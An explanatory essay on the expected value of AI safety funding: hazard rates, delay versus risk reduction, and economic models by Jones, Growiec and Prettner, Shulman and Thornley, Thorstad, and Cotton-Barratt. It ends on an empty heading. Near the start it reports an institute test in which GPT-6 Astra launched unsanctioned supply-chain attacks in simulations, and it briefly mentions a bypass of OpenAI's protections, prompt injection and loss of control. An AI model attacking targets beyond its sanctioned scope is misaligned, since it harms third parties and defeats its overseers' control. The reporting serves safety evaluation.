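# The expected value of AI safety research, international standards and adversarial testing: how far they reduce risk and how far they only delay it

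## What is being bought, and how does buying time differ from reducing risk?

Governments, companies and donors pay for AI safety research, international standards and adversarial testing partly because they fear a catastrophe, meaning an irreversible disaster such as human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over AI. Some of this spending may make a catastrophe less likely, while some may only delay one. These two effects are easy to confuse because they look the same from outside for the first few years, but the estimated value of the spending can depend enormously on which one the estimator has in mind.

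### The three investments

AI safety research is work on making AI systems do what people intend, which is called alignment, and on noticing when they don't. The funder Coefficient Giving recently granted $160 million for alignment research to Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient Giving calls it its largest AI safety grant ever in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Resolution says in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that it could succeed either by speeding up progress on alignment or by producing evidence of why the problem is hard. Governments fund similar work on a smaller scale. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, runs a programme with £27 million in total funding, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

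A standard is an agreed requirement or procedure, binding or voluntary, for building, testing or running a system. In January, the European standards organisation ETSI (2026) published EN 304 223, which sets out 13 principles for securing AI systems across five phases, from design to end of life. It covers threats such as data poisoning, where an attacker corrupts the material a model learns from, and indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text the model will read. Because it is a cybersecurity standard, any effect it has on the chance of human extinction is indirect.

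Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm before someone else does. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the UK's AISI ran the model through simulated cybersecurity exercises with its protective filters off, to see whether it would attack targets outside the exercise. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) reports that it did, and at a higher rate than two earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker slips malicious code into software that other programs depend on. GPT-6 Astra ran such attacks in 29.2% of the simulations (Constantin, 2026), none of which harmed a real system.

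### Putting a value on it

The expected value of a decision is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. A 1% chance of losing $1 million has an expected value of minus $10,000, even though nobody ever loses exactly that sum. For spending against a catastrophe, the basic formula is:

V = (p₀ − p₁) × L − C

Here p₀ is the probability of catastrophe without the spending, p₁ is the probability with it, L is the loss the catastrophe would cause, and C is the cost of the spending, including any benefits people give up. Setting L requires putting a money value on lives, and that value is disputed. With L set at a placeholder of $100 trillion, somewhat less than one year of world output, a $160 million grant pays for itself if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by 1.6 in a million.

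The required change is so small that the grant looks like an obvious bargain, but that conclusion is only as reliable as the estimates of p₀ and p₁. Somebody has to make those estimates by judgement, because nobody can detect a change of 1.6 in a million in the probability of something that has never happened.

The formula also gives different results for a whole programme and for the next dollar. The marginal value is the expected benefit of the next unit of spending, as distinct from the average over all of it. Resolution's grant consists of a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring success and computing needs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the base lowers the probability of catastrophe by 2 in a million, and the second part lowers it by only another 0.2 in a million because the most promising projects already have money. With the placeholder loss of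 $100 trillion, the whole grant buys $220 million of benefit for $160 million, but the last $52 million buys only $20 million of that benefit. A funder who looked only at the average would pay for both parts and lose $32 million on the second.

### How risk adds up over time

Both probabilities in the formula cover the whole future, but risk accumulates month by month. The hazard rate is the probability per unit of time that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Cumulative risk is the hazard rate added up over a period. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives an example from an economic model in which the catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. At a hazard rate of 0.01 a month, the cumulative risk over twelve months is 0.12. The probability of a catastrophe in that period is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. This is slightly less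 than 12% because the catastrophe can happen in a later month only if it has not happened in an earlier one.

*How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, suggests that a government could require AI companies to incur less than 1% existential risk per month, as estimated by outside assessors. One company at that limit for a year is the 11% case above. If five companies did the same and their hazards added, the probability over the year would be about 45%. So a monthly limit that sounds strict can permit a lot of risk, depending on how long it applies and how many companies reach it.

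Time matters differently for different dangers. State risk builds up for as long as the world stays in a vulnerable condition. The reference entry *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid collision. If nobody can deflect asteroids, a collision by 2030 is more likely than one by 2029 because there is one more year in which it could happen. Transition risk, also called step risk, comes from taking a step, such as deploying a new system, however long one waits beforehand. The philosopher Nick Bostrom appears to have originated the distinction in the book *Superintelligence*.

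In Gan's model AI carries both transition risk and state risk, although it is perhaps the clearest example of transition risk in that entry. Training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows is a transition. A model in use carries state risk, because every month it has new chances to act against its developers' intentions. Slowing AI down by spreading the same gains in capability over more months therefore leaves the transition risk unchanged and adds months of state risk. A complete pause stops the transition risk for as long as it lasts, but the state risk from models already in use continues.

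### Lowering, postponing and learning

Spending can lower the risk from a given system, for example by funding a training method that makes a model less likely to deceive its developers, or by fixing a security hole. The system arrives on the same date as before, but with a smaller p₁.

It can also postpone the system. This is the aim of pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable AI systems advance, and the idea now has support inside the industry. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Postponement can also be a side effect. If a company needs three extra months to comply with a standard, its system arrives three months later, whether or not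 it is any safer.

Finally, spending can help people learn how risky a system is. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) distinguishes this from the first effect: safety work can make a system less likely to cause catastrophic harm, or it can provide information that helps people judge whether to deploy it. The information reduces risk only if someone acts on it. Suppose a developer's estimate of 20% is an average of two equally likely cases, a fairly sound system with a 5% risk and a bad one with a 35% risk. With a perfect test, the developer would learn which system it has. If the developer deploys regardless, the overall chance of catastrophe is still 20%. If it holds back the bad system until repairs bring the risk down to 15%, the overall chance drops to 10%. All of that reduction comes from the repairs, though without the test the developer might never have known to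 make them.

Something similar happened, at much lower stakes, when the US government's testing centre, CAISI, found a way around the security protections on OpenAI's systems. OpenAI reports that it fixed the flaws within one business day. The finding made the systems safer only because OpenAI acted on it.

Postponing a technology can either help or hinder learning about it. In *Technology Speed Limits*, a theoretical model published in 2026, society learns about a dangerous technology by waiting or by developing it further. Waiting has a drawback because people are impatient, and development is risky because it is irreversible. In the model, restraint today is valuable because it keeps open the option of halting later if the news in the meantime is bad. But some lessons only come from building the technology. *Technology Speed Limits* concludes that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause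 on giant AI experiments was premature, because the more powerful systems built afterwards had not caused significant harm and had taught researchers a lot about benefits and dangers. That verdict is open to dispute, since an absence of harm so far is weak evidence about much stronger systems. Even so, a pause that also stops the experiments people would have learned from may buy time in which they learn very little.

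### One year of delay, worked through

Suppose that deploying a certain AI system carries a 20% chance of human extinction, and that humanity's future is secure if deployment goes well. The 20% is illustrative, since nobody has measured the actual risk. Under these assumptions, deploying today gives an 80% chance of a good outcome.

If the developer waits a year and nobody learns anything or improves the system in that time, the chance of catastrophe at deployment is still 20%. The overall prospects are slightly worse, because the world also faces a background risk of extinction from other causes, such as nuclear war or a pandemic. If that risk is 0.1% a year, the chance of a good outcome is the chance of surviving the year times the chance that deployment goes well, 0.999 × 0.80, or about 79.9%.

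If safety progress, the rate at which research and preparation lower the risk of a given capability, cuts the deployment risk by a tenth during the year, that risk falls from 20% to 18%. The chance of a good outcome is then 0.999 × 0.82, or about 81.9%.

| Choice | Risk at deployment | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 20% | 80.0% |
| Wait a year, no safety progress | 20% | 79.9% |
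| Wait a year, risk falls by a tenth | 18% | 81.9% |
| Get the same safety progress with no delay | 18% | 82.0% |

Waiting a year with progress gains about 1.9 percentage points over deploying now. Safety progress adds two points, and the extra year of background risk subtracts slightly less than a tenth of a point. The delay itself adds nothing. If researchers could do the same work before the original deployment date, the result would be slightly better than waiting, because the world would avoid that extra year of background risk. In practice research takes time, and a delay may be the only way to finish it before deployment. As Gan writes, "Extra time is valuable only if safety research turns it into protection." Whether a second or a tenth year of waiting is worthwhile depends on how much deployment risk falls that year compared with the background risk over the same year.

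When a pause and a research programme each depend on the other to reduce risk, their benefits can be counted twice. If together they bring the risk from 20% to 18%, an evaluator can't credit the full two percentage points to the pause and then again to the research.

A second source of error is the choice of end date. Suppose a system is due in January 2027, any catastrophe would follow soon after deployment, and an evaluator estimates the probability of an AI catastrophe before the end of that year. A one-year delay with no safety progress lowers that probability from 20% to zero, but the world faces the same 20% risk in January 2028. An evaluator who uses a fixed end date can't distinguish a reduction in risk from a postponement without also estimating the risk when the system is eventually deployed.

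The figure of a tenth is the weak point in the example. As Gan points out, nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes. If the true figure is close to zero, the third row of the table becomes nearly the same as the second.

### What a delay is worth by itself

A delay can still have value even if it leaves the eventual probability of catastrophe unchanged. In the 20% of cases where deployment kills everyone, a year's delay gives each person an extra year of life. The expected gain is 0.2 years per person, or about 73 days, which adds up to 1.6 billion years of life across a population of about eight billion.

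In the other 80% of cases, delay loses years of life. Bostrom counts only the interests of people already alive, about 62 million of whom die each year. He assumes that a successful superintelligence could bring medicine that raises remaining life expectancy to around 1,400 years. If so, each person who dies during the delay has an 80% chance of having missed that longer life. The expected loss is about 69 billion years of life, more than forty times the gain.

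That result depends heavily on treating a year in the distant future as equal to a year now. If future years are discounted at 3% annually, the middle rate in Bostrom's paper, 1,400 expected years count for only about 33. The loss shrinks to roughly 1.6 billion years, almost exactly the size of the gain. In Bostrom's own models, discounting also favours a later launch as long as life after the launch is no better than life before it, but it favours an earlier launch if life afterwards would be much better. For someone who also cares about all the generations that might follow, both sums matter little compared with the eventual probability of catastrophe, which a pure delay does not change.

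## How much is a lower probability of catastrophe worth?

The formula in the previous section needs a figure for L, the loss a catastrophe would cause, and $100 trillion was only a placeholder. Governments have a method for valuing a lower risk of death in money, and several economists and philosophers have applied it to AI or to catastrophes in general. Their estimates range from about 0.1% of national income a year to nearly all of it.

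### The value of a statistical life

Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their own chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life. It adds up what many people would pay for a small reduction in risk, and is not the price of any particular person.

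The estimates come from surveys or from behaviour, such as how much people spend on smoke alarms and how much extra pay they want for dangerous jobs. American agencies rely mostly on the wage evidence. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* gives the US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 as $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

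If each life is valued at $10 million, the lives of 330 million Americans are worth $3,300 trillion, 33 times the placeholder. With this value for L, Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant is worth its cost if it lowers the probability of human extinction by 1 in 20 million, even counting only American lives.

This extrapolates far beyond the evidence. Wage studies measure how people respond to tiny risks that fall on one worker at a time. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk might not pay $100,000 to avoid a 1-in-100 risk, because $100,000 is more than a year of American GDP per person (about $85,000). People could spread the payment over many years, but no labour market shows what they would pay to avoid a risk of everyone dying at once.

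### Jones's model

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) builds the best-known model of this kind. A society divides its income between consumption and protection against AI. The catastrophe is human extinction, which can happen only at the end of a period of about ten years. Anyone who survives past that date faces no further risk from AI. The society can't postpone the date, so the model is only about lowering risk.

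If the society spends a share x of its GDP on protection in each year of the period, the remaining risk is:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

There are three unknowns. The first, δ₀, is the initial risk, the probability of extinction with no spending, which Jones sets at 1% in his baseline. The second, φ, is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove, and its baseline is half. The third, α, describes how effective the spending is. Jones sets α using ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that would disappear if society spent one year's GDP on the problem, and his baseline for ξ is also half.

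Spending has diminishing returns because of the exponential term. At baseline, spending one year's GDP in total lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Spending a second year's GDP lowers it to 0.625%, and no amount of money lowers it below 0.5%.

The society should keep spending until the last dollar of consumption it gives up is worth as much as the safety that dollar buys. In symbols:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

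The left side is the value of a little more consumption today. On the right, −δ′(x) is how much the risk falls with a little more spending, V is the value of future life, and β discounts it to the present. Jones rearranges the equation to show that the ratio of protection spending to consumption equals the product of three numbers: the percentage fall in risk from a 1% increase in spending, the risk itself, and the value of remaining life measured in years of consumption. With cautious guesses of 0.01, 1% and 180, the ratio is 1.8%.

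He also derives an approximation that shows more clearly what drives the result:

share of GDP ≈ willingness to pay − 1/(ξT)

T is the length of the period in years. Willingness to pay is the value of removing all of the removable risk. Ten years from now, an average 40-year-old American will have about 30 years left to live, which Jones values at roughly 120 years of consumption after discounting. Removing half of a 1% risk of losing those years is worth 0.6 of a year's GDP. The second term subtracts 1/(0.5 × 10), or 0.2, because protection isn't perfectly effective, which leaves 40% of GDP. Jones notes that this is too large for the approximation to be valid, and the exact solution is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. That spending removes two-thirds of the removable risk and leaves a 0.67% chance of extinction.

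Changing one assumption at a time moves the answer a good deal:

| Assumption | Best share of GDP each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| One year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| One year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
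| Value of a life $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Risk arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| Some value for future generations | 29.5% | 0.56% |

More effective spending lowers the best share, from 15.8% to 12.5%, because the society needs less money to reduce the risk. Very ineffective spending lowers it too, because the money is better spent on something else.

Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing each unknown at random from a wide range. For example, the initial risk could be anything from 0% to 2%, and spending could remove anything from none to all of it. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. These percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose, so they don't mean that spending has a 65% chance of being worthwhile.

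### When is it best to spend nothing?

The zeros have a simple explanation. If even the first dollar of protection buys less than a dollar's worth of safety, the society shouldn't spend anything. In Jones's approximation this happens when:

ξ × T × willingness to pay < 1

At baseline the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If protection were five times less effective, the left side would be 0.6 and the best spending would be zero. The best spending would also be zero if the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, which would lower the left side to 0.3.

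This condition seems to contain a mistake, though, which affects all of the results above. At $10 million a life, eliminating a 1% risk is worth $100,000 a person, or a little more than one year's GDP per person. In the baseline, society spends more than that, 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, or nearly 1.6 years' GDP, to remove only a third of the risk.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version of the paper. Jones counts the protection from ten years of spending but compares it with the consumption people give up in only one of those years. If society pays for all ten years, T drops out of the condition. The left side at baseline is then 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the best spending is zero. Even the first dollar spent on protection, which is the most productive, buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety.

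Correcting the cost has the same effect on the ten-year results as dividing the risk by ten. With Jones's other baseline numbers, spending becomes worthwhile at an initial risk of about 2.4%. A 5% risk justifies spending 8.3% of GDP a year, and a 10% risk justifies the original 15.8%. Most of the simulated runs would also justify no spending, because Jones drew the risk from a range that stops at 2%. The abstract of Jones's later chapter keeps the original conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios.

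So the argument for large spending depends on a higher risk than Jones assumes. Many researchers think the risk is higher. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, in which the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. These estimates are judgements, and they don't refer specifically to the next ten years.

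The correction also makes the case for spending depend more on future generations. Jones's baseline gives them no value, and he argues that even a purely selfish society should accept the case. With the full cost counted, such a society should accept it at a risk of 5% but not at 1%. If the society also values a future population the size of today's, as in the last row of the table, a 1% risk justifies spending about 5% of GDP a year.

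### Does Covid-19 show what people will pay?

Jones first compares AI risk with the Covid-19 pandemic, without using the model. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the pandemic, mostly because people stayed away from shops and workplaces, in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of the population. If many experts think the risk from AI is at least that high, a similar effort might be reasonable.

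Jones says the analogy has many limitations. The pandemic was short, and few people believe that 4% was the right amount to spend. An earlier calculation by Jones and two colleagues suggests that people would have paid far more, 28% of GDP, to avoid a disease with a 0.44% mortality rate.

The comparison has other problems. The 0.3% is the death rate after people had taken precautions, so it corresponds to the remaining risk in the model, not the initial risk. Nor was the whole 4% loss a result of buying safety, since some of it had other causes and would have happened anyway. Most importantly, people knew roughly what they were getting, because staying at home reduces the spread of a respiratory virus and anyone could watch the case numbers fall. The pandemic is decent evidence that societies will make large sacrifices when they are frightened, but it provides very little evidence about whether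 a sacrifice of the same size would make AI safer.

### A planner who pays every year

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, get much bigger numbers by asking a different question. They imagine a benevolent planner at the moment AI takes over the world's important decisions. If the AI has the right goals and keeps them, the economy grows at between 5% and 40% a year and people prosper forever. Otherwise humanity dies out, immediately or later. They ask what fraction of consumption the planner would give up, every year from then on, to be certain of the good outcome.

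They conclude that the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption even for low estimates of the risk. They assume a 1% chance of extinction at the takeover and, if humanity survives that, a 1% chance of extinction fifty years later. The planner would then give up between 12% and more than 98% of consumption, depending on the growth rate and how heavily the planner discounts the future. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the share is 25%. It rises to 87.5% for a 10% chance of immediate extinction.

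These payments are hard to compare with a research budget. In an economy growing at 30% a year, someone who gives up a quarter of their consumption is only about a year behind where they would otherwise be. The payments also begin at the takeover, but Growiec and Prettner say that researchers must solve the problem before then.

The "low estimates" are also higher than they sound. Growiec and Prettner connect the two 1% figures with the views of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who puts the probability of an AI catastrophe below 0.01%. They reach that figure by assuming a 50% chance that AI capable of a takeover arrives, a 1% chance that it then takes over, and a risk of about 2% once it has. The planner is buying protection against only the last of these, the 2% risk that follows a takeover. Someone who shares LeCun's view and has to decide today faces a risk about 200 times smaller.

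Their results depend even more on θ, a measure of how quickly the benefit of extra wealth declines. When θ is 1, welfare rises without limit as wealth grows, but when θ is above 1 there is a ceiling. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the highest risk of immediate extinction the planner would accept in exchange for the boom is 45% at θ = 1, 0.28% at θ = 1.5, and about 0.001% at θ = 2, the value Jones uses. Growiec and Prettner calculate the payments with θ = 1, where the planner is most willing to risk extinction, so 10% is a cautious figure in that respect. But the model can't settle how much to spend, because a modest change in one disputed number cuts the acceptable risk from 45% to 0.28%.

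Growiec and Prettner's model gives future people more weight than Jones's baseline does. Its planner values all future consumption, including consumption after the present generation dies, but discounts it more the later it comes. Growiec and Prettner don't report what the payment would be if only people now alive mattered.

### An ordinary government budget

Shulman and Thornley, by contrast, try to stay within the rules that American agencies already use. They define a catastrophe as any event that kills at least five billion people, which includes disasters that humanity survives. From published estimates, they calculate that an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster in the next decade.

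Shulman and Thornley then describe a package of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and judge that it would lower the probability of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since the catastrophe would kill at least five billion of the world's nine billion people, this reduction would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At the low value of $7 million a life, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. They assume that the government pays all the costs at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years, discounted at 7% a year. The discounted benefit is $646 billion, which is more than the cost.

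About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans alive today, so the package passes a cost-benefit test even if future generations and foreigners are given no weight. With the Transportation Department's main figure for the value of a life, a 3% discount rate and a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which is more realistic according to the paper, the benefits are more than twenty times the cost.

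The package costs around 0.14% of American GDP a year, roughly a hundredth of Jones's baseline share. Most of the money goes to preparing for pandemics and very little to AI, with Shulman and Thornley allowing up to $10 billion over the decade for AI safety and governance. On their assumptions, the calculation shows that the package as a whole is worth its cost, but it doesn't show that the AI part is.

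Their second argument for the pandemic measures doesn't rely on guesses about unprecedented disasters. A pandemic as bad as Covid-19 happens about once a century, and Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Reducing the annual chance of another from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures cost. Nobody can make the same argument for AI, because there is no record of AI catastrophes to show how often they happen.

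### The assumption that money works

All of these calculations put a price on a reduction in risk and assume that spending can achieve it. Jones chose ξ = 0.5 as a round number in the middle of a range that runs from 0 to 0.99. Growiec and Prettner's calculation assumes that the planner's payment removes the risk completely. Shulman and Thornley support their figure of 0.1 percentage points by imagining 1,000 worlds that fit everything we know about ours. They think the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. That may well be right, but it is a judgement about how much the package would reduce the risk, which is what a funder wants to find out.

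These results don't measure what safety research has actually achieved, and evidence on that could change them completely. If the true ξ were close to zero, the best amount to spend in Jones's model would be zero, however much people valued their lives.

The shape of the curve is also an assumption. In Jones's function, the first dollar always does the most good. But research might have no effect on the risk until a large effort has been made, for instance if a method for controlling a very capable AI is useless until it is nearly complete. A small budget would then achieve nothing, and the choice would be between spending a lot and spending nothing. There could also be too few qualified people to hire. Several percent of American GDP is more than a trillion dollars a year, and no research field could quickly absorb that much money.

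Finally, Jones treats any reduction as permanent. Suppose a programme only delayed the danger from ten years away to twenty. An average 40-year-old would have 30 years left at the original date, and would keep ten of them if the catastrophe happened. Without discounting, the delay would be worth about a third as much to that person as removing the same risk permanently.

### Thorstad's objections

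Many philosophers think these sums are far too small because they leave out nearly everyone who might live in the future. Bostrom calculated that if Earth could support 10 million billion future lives, cutting the probability of an existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues that such numbers are inflated, especially when the estimated risk is high.

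In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad starts with a simple model in which each century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. With a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth only four centuries, because humanity probably won't last long. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Suppose people today cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave the risk in later centuries unchanged. The benefit is f × v, so removing this century's risk completely is worth only one more century. This benefit doesn't depend on the level of risk, r. At a higher r, the same fractional cut prevents more catastrophes, but preventing each one is worth less because another is likely to follow soon. If people instead cut this century's risk by a fixed number of percentage points, the benefit is smaller when r is higher.

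Thorstad tries several assumptions that might justify the very large values. If the second century is worth twice as much as the present one, the third three times as much, and so on, cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% is worth half the value of the present century. If every century is worth the same, but people could somehow make that cut in all future centuries too, it would be worth five-ninths of the present century's value.

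The most promising way to defend a high value for reducing risk is what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. On this view, today's danger is temporary, and if humanity survives it, later centuries will be almost completely safe. If risk were 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one (both numbers are invented), cutting this century's risk to 18% would be worth about 20 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century if risk stayed at 20%. Thorstad doubts that the hypothesis has much support. People working on AI risk often assume it without saying so, when they suppose that humanity will be safe once the first very capable systems turn out well. If AI systems in use continue to carry state risk, as they do in Gan's model, the safe period may never start.

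Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, makes three more specific objections. First, a tiny change in cumulative risk over a very long time can require an enormous change in the risk per century. For humanity to have even a 1-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years, the risk has to stay below about two in a million per century, which nobody alive today can arrange. Second, analysts overlook other dangers. One published estimate puts the cost of a $250 billion biosecurity programme at $18 to $50 per year of life saved. When Thorstad adds a total extinction risk of 20% a century and assumes that the programme helps only in this century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000. Third, the future population may be small. Some demographers expect birth rates to stay low enough that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, a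 tiny fraction of Bostrom's figure.

These are good objections to astronomical values, but they barely weaken the case based on people now alive. Jones's baseline gives future generations no weight, and most of the benefit in Shulman and Thornley's calculation goes to living Americans. A background risk of 20% a century is only about 0.2% a year, which barely shortens the thirty or forty years a middle-aged person can expect to live. Thorstad accepts that reducing existential risk may still be valuable. Alexandrie and Eden similarly argue in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective?* that many measures against global catastrophes probably pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, without being uniquely cost-effective.

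Giving up the astronomical values matters more to a donor than to a government. An American agency may pay up to about $10 million to save a life. Thorstad cites an estimate from the charity evaluator GiveWell that $5,000 spent on bed nets can save someone from malaria. At that price, $160 million would save 32,000 people. To save that many people on average, counting only the eight billion now alive, the grant to Resolution would have to lower the probability of extinction by 4 in a million, about 80 times the reduction needed to pass the American government's test.

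## How much risk does additional safety research remove?

Nobody has measured how much existential risk a year of safety research removes, so figures like Jones's ξ are guesses. But there is a reasonable theory of how the benefit of further research changes as a field grows, and direct evidence about some individual safety methods.

### Problems of unknown difficulty

Nobody knows whether making very capable AI safe would take another $1 billion of research or another $100 billion. *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research* (Owen Cotton-Barratt, 2014) introduced a series of posts about what a funder can do when the cost is this uncertain.

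The simplest version gives a problem a difficulty, D, which is the total spending that will solve it. Spending less than D achieves nothing. The funder doesn't know D even to the nearest factor of ten, so Cotton-Barratt suggests treating every order of magnitude within some plausible range as equally likely. D is then as likely to lie between $1 billion and $10 billion as between $10 billion and $100 billion. If x is the lowest plausible difficulty and y the highest, the chance of success by the time total spending reaches z is:

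P(z) = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Doubling the spending from z to 2z adds ln 2 / ln(y/x) to this chance, whatever z is. If the range runs from $100 million to $100 billion, each doubling adds 10 percentage points. The first doubling costs $100 million and the last costs $50 billion. The chance added by one more dollar is the derivative of P:

1 / (z × ln(y/x))

So the marginal value of research is inversely proportional to the amount already spent. A dollar added after $10 billion of spending does a tenth as much as a dollar added after $1 billion.

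That applies before any work has begun. A funder who has spent z without success knows that D is greater than z, so the chance that the next dollar solves the problem becomes 1 / (z × ln(y/z)). With $1 billion spent and an upper limit of $100 billion, another $160 million (the size of Resolution's grant) has a 3.2% chance of solving the problem. With $10 billion spent, the same sum has a 0.7% chance. The drop is less than tenfold because the remaining range of possible values for D is narrower.

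The upper limit, y, is the hardest number to guess, but it has little effect on the estimate because it appears inside a logarithm. Raising y a hundredfold, from $100 billion to $10 trillion, only halves the 3.2%. A funder who thinks the problem may be impossible should also multiply the estimate by the probability that it can be solved.

These percentages still overstate what the grant achieves, because other people would probably do much of the same research later. Cotton-Barratt treats extra money as bringing a solution forward. If the field is spending $1 billion a year when it finds the solution, an extra $160 million brings it forward by about two months. Two more months of cheap electricity from fusion power, one of the examples in the series, would be valuable, but solving AI safety two months earlier matters only if the dangerous system arrives during those months.

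The relevant z is therefore the total the field will have spent by the time that system arrives. *How much does work in AI safety help the world?* introduces an online calculator built on the same method, which has users enter the eventual size of the field for this reason. If the total will be $5 billion, the extra $160 million has a 0.7% chance of making the difference between failure and a solution. If a solution would remove a 5% risk of catastrophe, the grant lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 340 in a million. With the placeholder loss of $100 trillion, a reduction of 1.6 in a million would be enough to justify the grant's cost.

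This result uses only inputs I invented and a formula for representing ignorance. It includes no evidence about safety research, so it can't support the large benefit it appears to show.

### From one problem to a whole field

AI safety consists of many problems, and Cotton-Barratt argues that a field like this should also show logarithmic returns. Suppose it has ten problems that cost about $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million and ten that cost $100 million, and that solving any of them is equally useful. If researchers start with the cheapest, $10 million solves the first ten, another $100 million solves the next ten, and another $1 billion solves the rest, so each roughly tenfold increase in total spending brings the same additional benefit.

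There is some evidence for this pattern in other fields. Cotton-Barratt notes that the number of new drugs approved in the United States has grown roughly linearly while the resources spent developing them have grown exponentially. In 1978, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher described the same relationship for first-rate scientific discoveries.

Returns to research may diminish more slowly in new fields than in mature ones. Roland Wagner-Döbler found that the number of first-rate contributors grows with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with its square root in new ones. With square-root returns, quadrupling the size of a field doubles its output. AI safety is probably young enough to count as a new field, although the number of first-rate contributors is a crude measure of progress.

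### When the rule fails

*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* assumes that doubling the resources spent on a typical problem gives a 10% chance of solving it, and argues that few problems are more than ten times easier or harder than this. A problem ten times harder would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, for a 10% chance of success. Most problems that people can solve in principle are easier than that.

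The assumptions in the title matter because some problems have a threshold that everyone can see in advance. One commenter gives the example of a Covid-19 vaccine, where raising funding from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved nothing, since neither sum could pay for distributing doses to billions of people, while raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have made a difference. A safety method that is useless until it is nearly complete would behave the same way.

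Other problems have no plan of attack. Physicists don't work on teleportation, because nobody knows where to start. Around 2022, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, took roughly this view of alignment because it saw no promising approach to the core of the problem. If it was right, money could still help someone find a starting point, but the chance per doubling would be far below 10%.

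Sequential work is another exception, and the calculator leaves it out. Suppose a safety method needs three experiments, each takes six months, and each depends on the result of the one before. The work takes eighteen months whether ten researchers do it or a thousand. Starting earlier or delaying the dangerous system would help, but hiring more researchers wouldn't. In the extreme case, the field can't finish in time at any budget, so the marginal value of money is zero even though the problem could be solved with more time.

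These exceptions can make returns higher or lower than the formula predicts. A field near a threshold, for example, may get far more from its next doubling. Logarithmic returns are a sensible default assumption for a funder who knows almost nothing about how hard the whole problem is, but I wouldn't use them to decide between two particular research projects, because people usually have information about the projects that the formula leaves out.

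### Counting research years

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, commissioned models of programmes that bring people into AI safety research. The models counted quality-adjusted research years, which adjust each year of work for the researcher's experience, ability and topic. The baseline was a year spent by a research scientist of standard ability on adversarial robustness, which means making AI systems harder to fool.

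The results varied enormously. Atlas, a $9 million programme for students, was worth an expected 43 research years. A $5,200 social event at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, was worth an expected 150, or one research year for every $35. That is far less than it costs to hire a scientist for a year, and the figure depends on a judgement about how many researchers such an event persuades to change what they work on.

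How much risk research removes also depends on when it happens. In the models, each year of delay reduced the value of research by 20%, on the grounds that early work shapes how a field grows. One research year now was worth about six research years eight years later. Someone who thought research became 20% more valuable each year, because it could use more advanced AI models, would value a research year now at less than a quarter of one eight years later.

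The models were designed to estimate research years without converting them into lower risk, because the conversion would have needed strong assumptions about how research leads to safer AI. They also assigned no value to the work of politicians or lobbyists. The Center could use them to help choose between a workshop and a prize, but a programme could score well without making a catastrophe any less likely.

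### What one researcher achieves

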